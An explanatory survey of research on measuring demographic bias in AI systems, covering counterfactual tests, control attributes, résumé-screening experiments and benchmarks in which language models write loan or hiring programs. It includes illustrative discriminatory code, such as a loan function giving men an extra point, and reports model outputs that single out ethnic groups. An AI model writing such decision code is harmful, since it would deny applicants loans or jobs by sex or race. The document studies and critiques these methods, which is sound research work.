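Sometimes the same fact means different things in different groups, and a model needs the sensitive attribute to account for the difference. Jung and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model without a column for sex overestimates women's risk.

The history of group B could affect lending in a similar way. For example, a short job tenure might usually be a sign of an unreliable worker in group A, but of an unfair dismissal in group B.

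| | Long tenure, repay | Short tenure, repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 95% | 50% |
| Group B | 95% | 85% |

A bank might lend to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If it knew each applicant's group, it would approve 70 members of group A and all 100 of group B. Without that information, it would see only that short-tenure applicants repay 74.5% of the time on average, and it would refuse them all, including 70 members of group B, about 60 of whom would have repaid.

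US law would not let a lender use race in this way, but better neutral attributes can make doing so unnecessary. A column recording why each applicant's last job ended could separate the unreliable workers from the unfairly dismissed ones without mentioning the group, so adding it does more for fairness here than deleting a column.

Deleting the sensitive column also makes bias harder to detect. When Congress asked the Federal Reserve to study credit scores and discrimination, the Fed had to combine credit records with Social Security Administration data because consumer lending data lacked race. Bogen and colleagues describe the resulting 2007 study as one of the few robust public studies on the subject. A company can keep the sensitive column for audits while withholding it from the model that makes decisions, though some bias-reduction methods also need it during training.

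### Whether a test can change only race or sex

Critics argue that counterfactual tests also involve a questionable choice of controls, because they hold every attribute fixed except the one being tested. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that nobody can change a person's race and leave the rest the same, since race is a social category that shapes how people interpret everything else about that person.

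An employer may regard the same high school diploma as weaker evidence of ability when a Black applicant holds it than when a White applicant does, because segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. A researcher could instead give the Black applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly White school, but that would prompt other assumptions. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that qualifications cannot be presented in a race-neutral way in a racially stratified society.

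*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to sex and to causal diagrams, and discusses a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Žliobaitė and colleagues treat this as a case without discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the choice of department is not simply a separate effect of sex, because the association of mathematics with men is part of what being a man or a woman means in that society. They argue that holding the department fixed therefore removes part of what the test is supposed to study.

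They compare this to religion. Belief in the Pope's authority is part of Catholicism, so a researcher who tried to measure the effect of being Catholic while holding that belief fixed would no longer be measuring Catholicism as people know it.

Defenders of counterfactual tests have tried to describe more precisely what such a test changes. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists two leading proposals. The first is that the test changes the decision-maker's perception of race, and the second is that it changes one of the components that make up race. Under the first proposal, a name on a résumé changes only what the employer believes about the applicant.

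*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that a belief about someone's race brings other beliefs with it. Experiments have found that names common among Black Americans also lead people to make assumptions about income and criminal history. A prosecutor who reads that a Black and a White suspect each have no previous arrests may find this more surprising for the Black suspect, given how policing works. Giving the suspects the same record has then made them differ in how unusual they seem. The paper therefore treats deciding which facts to equalise as a moral judgement about who deserves the same treatment, and argues that researchers should state that judgement openly.

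*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) accepts that race is a social construction but argues that it can still be a cause. Its example is a bird that has learned to peck at red objects. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan, yet the colour still causes the pecking. On this account, race is likewise a summary of more specific attributes, and changing it means changing some of those. The researcher still has to judge which attributes belong to race and which are separate, but must state that judgement explicitly, so others can dispute it.

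In practice, the two sides disagree less than it seems. Mossé and colleagues cite the best-known résumé experiment, by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in which applications with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The result shows unequal treatment even if nobody can say how much of it was due to race and how much to assumptions about class. Kohler-Hausmann calls such studies important and valuable but objects to the claim that they isolate race. She thinks they persuade because people already believe that applicants with those qualifications deserve the same response.

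A counterfactual test can be read as a test of treatment. In 2020, the US Supreme Court described a test in which courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". This is easy to do with a program that takes a table as input, and a different decision proves that the program treats two people with otherwise identical records differently.

The objection is stronger when a program passes. The bank in the tenure example would pass perfectly because it never uses group membership, but its approval rates would still differ by 16 points between groups. If employers had discriminated, the bank would fail the stricter test that Kusner and colleagues propose, which would change tenure as well as group membership. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's criticism applies more directly to this stricter test, because the test relies on a causal diagram that separates group membership from its effects.

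Language models are harder to test than simple programs, because changing the name on a résumé may change how the model interprets the rest of it. Researchers can examine this by varying the neutral attributes along with the name. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better résumés raised callbacks more for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. A test that used a single résumé would have missed this difference, and its estimate of the callback gap would have depended on that résumé's quality.

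## Deliberately irrelevant attributes as controls

When a language model writes a program that uses race, it may have selected race specifically, or it may use every attribute in the prompt. To distinguish these cases, researchers count how often the model also uses irrelevant attributes, such as favourite colour.

Suppose three models each write 100 loan programs from a list that includes race and favourite colour.

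| | Programs that use race | Programs that use favourite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 90 |
| Model B | 90 | 10 |
| Model C | 10 | 10 |

Models A and B have the same Code Bias Score for race. Model A seems to copy the whole list of attributes into its programs, so its use of race doesn't show that it selected race in particular. Model B usually leaves out favourite colour and keeps race, so it must treat the two attributes differently. This difference between the models hardly matters to an applicant, since both write programs that use race.

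### The seven augmented datasets

Bui and colleagues built this control into all seven of their tasks. They took three from Huang and colleagues and four from earlier fairness research.

| Task | What the program predicts | Attributes in total | Examples of neutral attributes | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | How common violent crime is | 15 | Poverty, unemployment | Race, foreign-born |
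| COMPAS | Reoffending | 16 | Earlier convictions | Age, race, sex |
| Income | How much a person earns | 12 | Occupation, education | Age, race, sex |
| Employment | How well an employee performs | 12 | Joining year, experience | Age, sex, city |
| Insurance | What a customer is charged | 10 | Smoking, body mass index | Age, sex, region |
| Credit | Creditworthiness | 17 | Savings, size of the loan | Age, race, sex |
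| Law | Passing the bar exam | 12 | Grades, admission test score | Age, race, sex |

Each list has at most 11 neutral attributes and the same three nonsense ones: an ID number, a favourite colour and a favourite prime number. The nonsense attributes make up 18% to 30% of a list. They are especially easy to reject in the crime task, because its rows describe communities and a favourite colour only makes sense for a person.

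The researchers prepared 50 versions of the prompt for each task, 350 in all, and shuffled the attributes so that position would not favour any of them. In every prompt, they told the model that it could use any listed attribute.

In the machine-learning pipelines written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, sensitive attributes appeared 89.1% of the time and nonsense attributes 11.0% of the time. The seven lists contain 20 sensitive attributes, and Llama wrote 50 programs per task, so it could have used a sensitive attribute 1,000 times. It did so about 890 times, but used a nonsense attribute only about 115 times out of a possible 1,050. Llama therefore resembles model B. The other models also dropped nonsense attributes selectively, and the same pattern appeared when the models wrote if-then rules.

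### Whether the models chose to keep sensitive attributes

Bui and colleagues conclude that keeping sensitive attributes is "a deliberate choice rather than an inability to filter information". Their results support the claim that the model could filter, since otherwise it would have kept favourite colour as well. However, the control does not show that keeping race was deliberate, because it does not reveal why the model kept it.

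Another possible explanation is that the prompt includes the rule "make sure to only use useful attributes". A model following this rule would drop favourite colour and keep any attribute it treated as useful for predicting the label. Sex and race help predict some labels, such as high income in the Adult data.

Language models can often judge from an attribute's name whether it will be useful for prediction. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave models only a description of a prediction task and the names of the attributes. The best models picked attributes that predicted the outcome about as well as those picked by LASSO, a standard statistical method that needs the data itself.

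In *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, Memar, Wang and Agah (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B attribute names and summary statistics and had it select attributes for a predictor. They measured AUC, which on the Adult dataset is the probability that a predictor ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. A predictor trained on the selected attributes scored 0.914, compared with 0.922 for one trained on all 13.

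The names may matter less in tasks with yes-or-no labels, such as income and credit. When Memar and colleagues replaced the names with meaningless ones for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, its average AUC on such tasks fell by only 0.016. Its performance fell much more on tasks with numerical outcomes.

One pipeline in the paper by Bui and colleagues also fits this explanation. Llama wrote that it had left out the favourite colour and prime number because they might not be relevant to the prediction, but it kept race and foreign-born status. However, a model's explanation does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

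The effect of different instructions provides more evidence. The table shows how often four models used sensitive attributes in their pipelines.

| Model | No instruction | "Avoid biased code" | "Do not use sensitive attributes" | Sensitive attributes listed by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 86% | 57% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79% | 74% | 38% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 83% | 59% | 9% |
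| CodeGemma 7B | 99% | 97% | 91% | 76% |

(The instructions in the headings are paraphrases.)

The three larger models almost stopped using the attributes once the prompt listed them by name, so their tendency to use them was not fixed. A general request to avoid bias had little effect, and Gemma used sensitive attributes more often after it. The last two columns may differ partly because the models did not count age, city or region as sensitive. This cannot fully explain the difference, because Llama included race and foreign-born status in the pipeline even when told not to use sensitive attributes.

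Bui and colleagues also showed the models 560 programs, half of which used sensitive attributes, and asked whether each one did. The models recognised the use of these attributes about equally well in pipelines and in if-then rules. The researchers take this as a sign that the models are aware of what they are doing, but a model that can identify race as sensitive when asked may still not do so while writing a program.

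*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) reports similar behaviour in an agent called AIDE, which built pipelines for detecting skin cancer. When the instructions only asked it to be fair towards different skin tones, its pipelines neither measured fairness nor included steps to improve it. When the instructions named specific methods, every pipeline included them, but the results did not become fairer.

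The most likely explanation is that the models treat race and sex as ordinary predictors unless an instruction names them, though Bui and colleagues leave the cause to future research. If this explanation is right, the programs are no less risky, because fairness through unawareness forbids using race to predict default. But it would mean that telling a model to use only relevant attributes will not reliably remove race.

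### Control attributes that would tell more

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for a similar control in medical research. The control variable must have no causal link to the outcome, and it must be subject to the same sources of bias as the variable of interest.

Favourite colour meets the first condition but probably not the second. Many published tables have columns for age and sex, so a model may have learned to include them by default. It would not have learned to do this for favourite prime numbers. ID numbers are common in real tables, but programmers routinely remove them before training a predictor, so a model may have learned to leave them out.

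A better control, such as month of birth, would look like ordinary information about an applicant but be almost useless for predicting repayment. Researchers could also vary the description of a sensitive attribute, telling the model in some prompts that sex predicts repayment in this dataset and in others that it does not. Here is how three hypothetical models would respond.

| Attribute offered | Keeps ordinary personal data by habit | Keeps whatever predicts repayment | Keeps predictors unless they are sensitive |
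|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |
| Month of birth | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| Missed payments last year | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Sex, described as predictive | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |
| Sex, described as not predictive | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |

A test with only favourite colour and sex, described as predictive, cannot distinguish the first two models. Adding month of birth would separate them.

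Missed payments serve a different purpose because they predict repayment but are not sensitive. Suppose a model uses missed payments in 95% of its programs and sex in 60%, although both predict repayment equally well in this dataset. The model then limits its use of sex to some extent. If it used both in 95% of programs, fairness would have no visible effect on its choice of attributes. If it used sex more often than missed payments, it would seem to favor the sensitive attribute. Only the last result would support a strong reading of "deliberate choice".

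The programs that Bui and colleagues collected already contain neutral attributes, so counting how often the models kept them would be an easy first step. Matching attributes by how well they predict the label is harder because it requires real values, which the race column that the researchers added to German Credit doesn't have.

The values in a control column can accidentally carry relevant information. If a company issues ID numbers in the order people join, the numbers indicate job tenure. If men and women tend to prefer different colours, favourite colour becomes a weak proxy for sex.

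### Edits that carry no demographic meaning

Résumé tests need a similar control. If a model changes its answer when the applicant's name changes, it might also have changed its answer after any other small edit. Researchers can check this by rewording a sentence, adding typing errors or substituting another name from the same group.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses 919 medical exam questions to show why a control is needed. Changing the patient's gender altered the answer of the language model DeepSeek-R1 in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence altered it in 14.1%. Without the paraphrasing result, the gender result would look like strong evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

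The size of the edit matters because a longer change gives the model more to react to. Yang and colleagues therefore limit each paraphrase to about the same share of the text as the demographic edit. With this control, only five of 120 tests on another medical dataset still found a significant effect of the patient's gender or of writing style.

Some bias remains after such a comparison. Yang and colleagues found a clear gender bias in a consistent direction when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies. Counting changed answers alone could miss this. Suppose a paraphrase changes 15 of 100 hiring decisions, eight from yes to no and seven from no to yes. Changing a man's name to a woman's also changes 15 decisions, but 14 go from yes to no, so only the name change consistently harms applicants.

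Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, applied several of these controls to hiring. They tested four embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers and can rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement. For each résumé in the top five, the researchers changed the first name to one associated with another gender or race. On average, 45.75% of these résumés then dropped out of the top five.

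Substituting a name from the same group had a very similar effect. The replacement names were about as common in a large collection of text as the originals, so rarity is unlikely to explain the result. Typing errors and spacing changes also pushed résumés out of the top positions, though usually less often than name changes did. In one model, mistral-embed, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 72.76% of résumés from the top five. That edit affects the whole page, so a same-group name is a fairer comparison for a name change.

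Seshadri and colleagues conclude that some apparent unfairness may come from general instability, but the direction of the changes suggests that instability doesn't explain all of it. With mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63.28% of résumés from the top five, while the opposite change removed 27.93%. If the model were merely unstable, the two figures should be similar. The other three models were more sensitive to changes from women's names to men's, so averaging all four would hide some of the difference between the two directions.

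Another control is to score the same résumé again without editing it. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) scored 572 résumés seven times each, using two recent OpenAI models and two "decision models", which choose between fixed options without writing text. The table shows how much the five-person shortlists changed.

| Model | Candidates displaced on reruns | Candidates displaced after demographic edits |
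|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5% to 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7% to 14.8% |
| JEV | 2.9% | 0% to 8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8% to 23.5% |

Testing a new name once would reveal little about bias in GPT-6 Luna, because about 30% of its shortlist changes on a rerun even when the name stays the same. GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists changed less after demographic edits than on reruns. This may be because a rerun rescores every candidate, while the demographic test rescored one candidate and held the others fixed. The rerun figure therefore probably overstates how much random change to expect in the demographic test.

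Adding the line "Gender: Male" displaced 17.6% of Laya's shortlisted candidates, and adding "Gender: Female" displaced 15.7%, so most of the effect seems to come from adding a line at all. Reruns would not reveal this, because they measure only randomness and Laya always gives the same answer to the same text. A test also needs a neutral edit to measure sensitivity to wording. Otherwise, every change could be wrongly attributed to the demographic edit.

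### When supposedly irrelevant details matter

Favourite prime numbers are clearly irrelevant to a loan, but it is harder to tell whether the hobbies and languages on a résumé are relevant to a job. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used hobbies and languages to test whether hiring models discriminate when résumés have no names.

Researchers collected 100 job advertisements in Singapore and generated one plain résumé for each. They then made 40 more versions of each résumé, five for each of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women), by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with that group. A Chinese man's résumé might mention Mandarin and a robotics club, and a Malay woman's might mention Malay and traditional dance. All 41 versions listed the same work experience and qualifications.

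Eighteen language models judged the résumés in two ways:

- In the **direct comparison**, a model saw one of the 40 versions beside the plain résumé and chose the stronger candidate or declared a tie. The researchers ran each pair in both orders. If the additions are irrelevant, each group's win rate should be 50%, with a tie counting as half a win.
- In **score and shortlist**, a model gave each résumé a score from 1 to 100. The researchers then calculated how often each group had a résumé with the top score for a job. If every version gets the same score, this rate is 100% for all groups.

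They ran both tests with and without a request for a short rationale before the verdict.

| Test | Gap between best and worst group | Average distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 6.5 points | 10 points |
| Direct comparison with rationale | 7.2 points | 11 points |
| Score and shortlist | 6.3 points | 70 points |
| Score and shortlist with rationale | 7.2 points | 76 points |

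Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally did best, and those associated with Malay and Indian applicants did worst. Asking for a rationale slightly increased the average gap, but the effect varied between models and its direction was not statistically significant.

The large distances in the scoring test do not measure discrimination between groups. Suppose that for each job, a model gives one randomly chosen résumé 85 points and the other 40 résumés 84. Each group has five of the 41 résumés, so it would have the top score for about 12% of jobs. That is 88 percentage points below the ideal of 100%, even though no group has an advantage.

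The direct comparison has a different problem, because the plain résumé has no section for languages and hobbies. Résumés with that section won more often in every group.

| Type of job | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly male workforce | 59% | 58% | 56% | 56% |
| Mostly female workforce | 64% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced workforce | 65% | 61% | 59% | 58% |

In jobs with a balanced workforce, even the lowest group was 8 points above the supposed ideal of 50%. The models apparently tended to pick the résumé with more information. Tan and colleagues left the section on hobbies and languages out of the plain résumé because almost any entry could suggest a particular background. The differences between groups are still informative because all groups were compared with the same plain résumé, but the distance from 50% reflects both bias and this tendency to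 pick the fuller résumé.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) used 620 résumés for jobs in Australia and included a control version whose extra section had no ethnic associations. When nine models chose between each résumé and one without the section, the control version won 64.8% of the time. Versions whose section had ethnic associations, including Anglo ones, won between 58.8% and 63.4% of the time, so most of the advantage came from having the section at all.

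Forbidding ties also exaggerated the differences. When the models had to choose between minority and Anglo résumés, the ratio of their selection rates was 0.39, far below the 0.8 threshold of the US four-fifths rule. That disparity disappeared when Chen and Xiao allowed ties, and seven of the nine models then declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons. When the models scored résumés individually, the average difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

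These findings do not fully explain the results from Singapore, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and still found differences between groups. Part of the reason may be that the Singapore résumés listed languages associated with each group in addition to English, while Chen and Xiao listed only English for every applicant.

The details may also have been relevant to some jobs. An employer might reasonably see a robotics club as evidence of a software engineer's technical interest, or first-aid volunteering as useful experience for a nurse. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it cannot fully explain the results, because the overall order of the ethnic groups was similar across the three types of job.

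They also ran a smaller test with four models in which the résumés differed only in the languages listed. The version with Chinese languages had the highest win rate in all four models. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points across the models.

This rules out hobbies as the only cause, but languages may be relevant to the job. The researchers excluded advertisements that required a particular language, yet a model could still reasonably treat Mandarin as useful for serving customers in a country where about 74% of people are Chinese. A preference for Mandarin speakers could also disadvantage Malay and Indian applicants, so a court or employer might still have to decide whether the job justified it, even if the test assumes that language is irrelevant.

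A more practical approach is to make the added details equally relevant for every group. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) adds awards and roles that relate to the applicant's profession but also hint at race or gender. Seshadri and colleagues come close to this design with one pair of résumés, in which one applicant mentors at Black Girls Code and the other at Girls Who Code. Both roles show an interest in teaching programming, so a preference between them is harder to explain by job skills than a preference for a robotics club over a dance group.

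## Tests in which a model writes the decision program

When a language model writes a program to judge résumés, one biased line can affect everyone who applies, whereas a biased answer from a model judging résumés one at a time affects one applicant. In tests of such programs, a researcher gives the model a task and a list of attributes, the model writes the code, and a checker finds which attributes affect the decision.

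Given income, savings and sex, a model might write this function:

```
def approve(income, savings, sex):
    score = 0
    if income >= 40000:
        score += 2
    if savings >= 5000:
        score += 1
    if sex == "man":
        score += 1
    return score >= 3
```

Men get an extra point, but it changes the decision only for people with a high income and low savings. Such a man scores 3 and gets the loan, while a woman with the same finances scores 2 and does not.

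### From insults to neutral prompts

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the Code Bias Score in *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*. They showed models two harmless functions, one for finding bad cars and one for finding delicious apples, followed by the first line of a third. In one prompt, that line named the function `find_disgusting_people` and gave ethnicity as the only attribute. InCoder, one of the models, completed the function with code that selected Hispanic people.

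The researchers combined 49 adjectives with eight attributes to make 392 prompts. Most of the adjectives were insults or other negative words, and 12 were favourable. Scores ranged from 9.4% for the smallest model to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, which then powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

Both sample functions in these prompts selected items by the value of an attribute, so a model that followed the pattern had to single out a group of people. Codex scored about as high with random positive adjectives (82.4%) as with the main list of negative ones (80.2%). Codex was also the best of the tested models at programming, so its score may partly reflect how well it followed the pattern. *FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer models usually refuse such requests.

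Huang and colleagues used neutral prompts instead. They had GPT-4 write 3,000 scenarios about income, employment and health insurance. They kept 334 after removing near-duplicates, trivial tasks and prompts that invited bias, such as a request to predict creditworthiness from gender.

| Model | Biased by age | Biased by gender | Biased by any sensitive attribute | Programs that did the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
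| PaLM 2 CodeChat | 12.0% | 13.5% | 19.5% | 33.2% |
| Claude Instant | 34.1% | 49.1% | 61.4% | 54.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.0% | 23.4% | 43.4% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 52.1% | 34.1% | 76.6% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4 | 39.5% | 38.9% | 60.8% | 60.8% |

Bias was therefore common even without insults. PaLM 2 had the lowest bias scores, but only a third of its programs did what the prompt asked. A program that makes no usable decision can show little bias, so PaLM 2's low scores may partly reflect poor programming.

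The researchers also gave GPT-3.5-turbo five differently worded prompts with the same meaning, and the share of programs biased by gender ranged from 25.7% to 44.7%. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in the table, so a small difference between models tested with a single wording is weak evidence that one is more biased than the other.

### How the checkers work

**Executed test cases** apply the counterfactual test by running the program. Huang and colleagues' software tries every combination of the values it collects from the generated code. It would detect men's extra point in the loan function above only if one of those combinations had a high income and low savings.

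Huang and colleagues found no false alarms when they checked one model's programs by hand. The larger set of values caught every biased program in that check, but it increased the running time from about one minute to 66 minutes. People also had to judge the programs that did not run.

**Keyword matching** searches the program's text. Du and colleagues' checker looks for a line that names a group, such as "man", and reads how many points the next line adds or subtracts. It agreed with human reviewers on 96% of 200 programs. It works partly because the prompts include a sample function that adds up points, which makes models more likely to use the same format. The checker could miss a program that rejects women outright instead of subtracting points.

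**A language model can also read the code.** Bui and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to reason step by step and list the inputs that influence each program's prediction. Its lists were correct for 98% of 126 programs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. The other four models they tested scored between 92% and 97%. They chose Gemma because it did best on these programs, so its accuracy on others may be slightly lower.

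GPT-4o did much worse as a checker for Du and colleagues, matching human reviewers' judgments on only 68% of programs. They had asked it to begin its answer by saying true or false to whether the code was biased, so it could not reason first. Listing the inputs that affect a prediction may also be easier than judging bias.

Here is how the three methods would handle five programs.

| Program | Executed test cases | Keyword matching for points | Language model reading the code |
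|---|---|---|---|
| Gives men an extra point | Detects it if a test profile is near the cut-off | Detects it | Detects it |
| Rejects all women without using points | Detects it | May miss it | Detects it |
| Loads sex but drops it before deciding | Finds no bias | Finds no bias | Finds no bias if it reads the code correctly |
| Trains a predictor on sex and income | Can test it only after training | May miss it | Reports sex as an input |
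| Approves only full-time workers, all of whom are men | Misses the gap | Misses the gap | Misses the gap |

Bui and colleagues rejected tests that run the code as too resource-intensive for pipelines. They also rejected simple keyword searches, because a program may mention a column and later drop it.

### If-statements compared with pipelines

Bui and colleagues gave ten models two prompts for each task. One required if-then rules, and the other required a machine-learning pipeline with a particular method, such as a random forest or logistic regression. Both prompts included the same attributes.

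On average, a sensitive attribute appeared in 87.7% of pipelines and 59.2% of if-statement programs, according to the paper's abstract. The main text gives averages of 88.3% and 58.7%. The rate was higher in pipelines for 178 of 200 combinations of model, dataset and sensitive attribute.

A test based only on if-statements can miss how a model behaves when it builds a pipeline. In the income task, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B showed no statistically significant use of race in its if-statements but included race in 94% of its pipelines.

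The size of the difference depends on how many attributes the prompt lists. Using the crime dataset, the researchers varied the number of neutral attributes from 5 to 90. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Neutral attributes offered | Sensitive attributes used in if-statements | Sensitive attributes used in pipelines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 90 | 20% | 93% | 73 points |

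The fall in if-statements does not necessarily mean that the model became more careful about fairness. Each attribute in an if-then program needs its own rule, and 90 rules would be tedious to write, whereas a pipeline can include another column by adding one name to a list. A programmer who chose 15 of 95 attributes at random would include race in only 16% of programs.

The main comparison used at most 11 neutral attributes per task. The average gap would probably have been larger with more attributes and smaller with fewer. A researcher who wants to know how a model would handle a company's data should therefore give the model about as many attributes as that data contains.

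### Warnings, difficulty and recognition

Bui and colleagues then added warnings to the prompts. The table gives averages for nine models, except for the first row, which also includes GPT-5 Mini. The warnings are paraphrased.

| Warning | If-statements | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 88% |
| Avoid biased code | 58% | 90% |
| Avoid biased code, and think step by step | 48% | 82% |
| Do not use sensitive attributes | 47% | 66% |
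| Do not use sensitive attributes, and think step by step | 41% | 58% |

A general warning made almost no difference, while forbidding sensitive attributes helped more. Even with the most effective warning in the table, pipelines used sensitive attributes 17 percentage points more often than if-statements did.

A prompt that names the protected attributes can reduce or increase bias, depending on what else it includes. Huang and colleagues listed six protected attributes and asked GPT-4 to avoid bias for them, without forbidding their use. The share of biased programs fell from 60% to 36%. When the prompt also included several examples of unbiased code, the share rose to 69%. The researchers suspect that the longer prompt confused the model by mentioning sensitive attributes more often.

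Difficulty explains little of why pipelines use sensitive attributes more often than if-statements do. Bui and colleagues asked models for pipelines of three lengths, each time telling them not to use sensitive attributes. The shortest version, which only loaded the data and selected columns, used them 63% of the time. The standard version did so 66% of the time, and a long version with extra steps for tuning and evaluation did so 70% of the time. All three rates were well above the 47% for if-statements with the same instruction.

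Recognition does not seem to explain it either. In the recognition test described earlier, average accuracy differed by less than 1.2 percentage points between pipelines and if-statements.

This test was fairly easy, though, because a model could do well by looking for words such as "race" and "sex", without working out whether the program used them. Every biased program contained at least two sensitive attributes, and the unbiased programs came from prompts that listed none.

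Huang and colleagues found much weaker recognition when they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to find bias in its own programs. It identified 19% of the programs biased by age and 12.5% of those biased by education. Giving a model the results of tests run on its program reduced bias more than warning it did. When GPT-4 received these results and was asked to think step by step about which attributes might cause bias, its bias rate fell from 60% to 5%. In a manual check of ten repaired programs, however, three no longer worked in a similar way to the originals.

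### Whether including race is the same as discriminating

The main objection to the comparison is that it equates writing a discriminatory rule with including race as an input. A program with a rule that rejects Black applicants discriminates whenever the rule applies, whereas the effect of including a race column in a pipeline depends on training, and the trained predictor may not use the column.

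Bui and colleagues accept this but reply that including the column creates a potential for discrimination, and that fairness research advises against it when the stakes are high. They also checked by hand 180 pipelines that included sensitive attributes, to see whether any used them to reduce bias, and found that all 180 used them as ordinary predictors.

The manual check rules out one innocent explanation, but it does not show that pipelines would discriminate more often than if-statements. If every if-statement program that uses sex changed at least one person's decision, that would be about 59 programs in 100. Pipelines would be worse only if more than 59 of the 88 that include sex, or about two-thirds, did the same after training.

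They might well exceed that share. Logistic regression usually gives every column some weight, so changing an applicant's sex could change the decision for someone close to the cut-off. A small decision tree is more likely to leave out the sex column. Bui and colleagues did not train the predictors, so their results cannot answer the question.

The risk is still a reason to check pipelines. A reviewer can easily spot a rule that gives men an extra point, but can see a predictor's weight on sex only after training.

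### Forced, optional and two-stage selection

Running programs on real records can show how many people a rule affects. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* did this with three datasets and 100 functions generated by GPT-4o for each setting. The researchers changed one attribute in every record and counted a function as biased if its decision changed for more than 10% of people. They chose this threshold themselves, partly to avoid counting isolated cases. A function that treated 9% of people differently because of their sex would pass, but it would fail Huang and colleagues' stricter test.

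They compared four ways of offering the attributes:

- **Forced:** the function must use every attribute.
- **Optional:** the model chooses the attributes it considers essential.
- **Two-stage:** the model first says what information the task needs, then sees the list and chooses.
- **Fairness-aware:** the prompt also explains what a protected attribute is and names the one being tested.

On the credit data, making selection optional lowered the share of functions biased by sex but raised the share biased by age from 85% to 94%. One likely reason is that each attribute has more influence when a function uses fewer of them. For example, GPT-4o largely stopped relying on housing, which affected 83% of functions with forced selection and only 3% with optional selection.

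Results for the other prompts varied widely between attributes.

| Dataset and attribute | Optional | Two-stage | Fairness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| Adult, age | 99% | 93% | 0% |
| Adult, sex | 78% | 36% | 0% |
| Adult, marital status | 93% | 87% | 0% |
| COMPAS, sex | 74% | 58% | 0% |
| COMPAS, race | 7% | 80% | 0% |

Two-stage selection almost eliminated bias by sex on the credit data but greatly increased bias by race on COMPAS. The researchers conclude that the list of attributes influences the model more than its own initial answer does. That does not explain the increase for race, because the list was the same in both cases. Perhaps the model's initial answer mentioned demographic information, which led it to choose race from the list. Reading those answers would show whether this happened.

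The fairness-aware prompt brought every score to zero. This agrees with Bui and colleagues' finding that models respond best when a prompt names the attributes to avoid. The prompt therefore works only as well as the user's list of protected attributes. Someone who named sex but forgot marital status might still get a program that favours married people.

The values listed for each attribute can also influence the program. Rabbi and colleagues built 343 tasks in which the prompt defines a person's attributes and their possible values. In the journalism task described earlier, the only majors are journalism and communication, and communication skill can only be "high" or "very high".

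Every person the program could assess is therefore reasonably well qualified. If a model writes the program as though it must reject someone, the program has to use either small differences in qualifications or a sensitive attribute. Adding an unrelated major and a low skill level to the possible values would let the program reject people for weak qualifications. If other tasks also list only favourable values, the benchmark may overstate how often models would discriminate when applicants' qualifications vary.

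### Which groups get extra points

The Code Bias Score counts biased programs but does not show whom they favour. Du and colleagues studied whom such programs favour, using 1,045 prompts and 11 models. For most prompts, a model saw a sample function that used no sensitive attributes, then wrote its own function to score job candidates, college applicants or patients.

They measured $R$, the share of answers that leave out sensitive attributes, and $E$, how evenly the remaining answers distribute points between groups. $E$ is 1 if every group gets the same number of points and 0 if one group gets them all. They combined the two into a FairScore:

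$$\text{FairScore} = R + E - RE$$

A model can get a high FairScore even when individual programs it writes are biased. Suppose a model writes ten hiring functions. Four give women two extra points, four give men two extra points, and two ignore sex. Then $R$ is 0.2 and $E$ is 1, so the FairScore is a perfect 1. But an employer would use only one of the ten functions, and eight of them discriminate.

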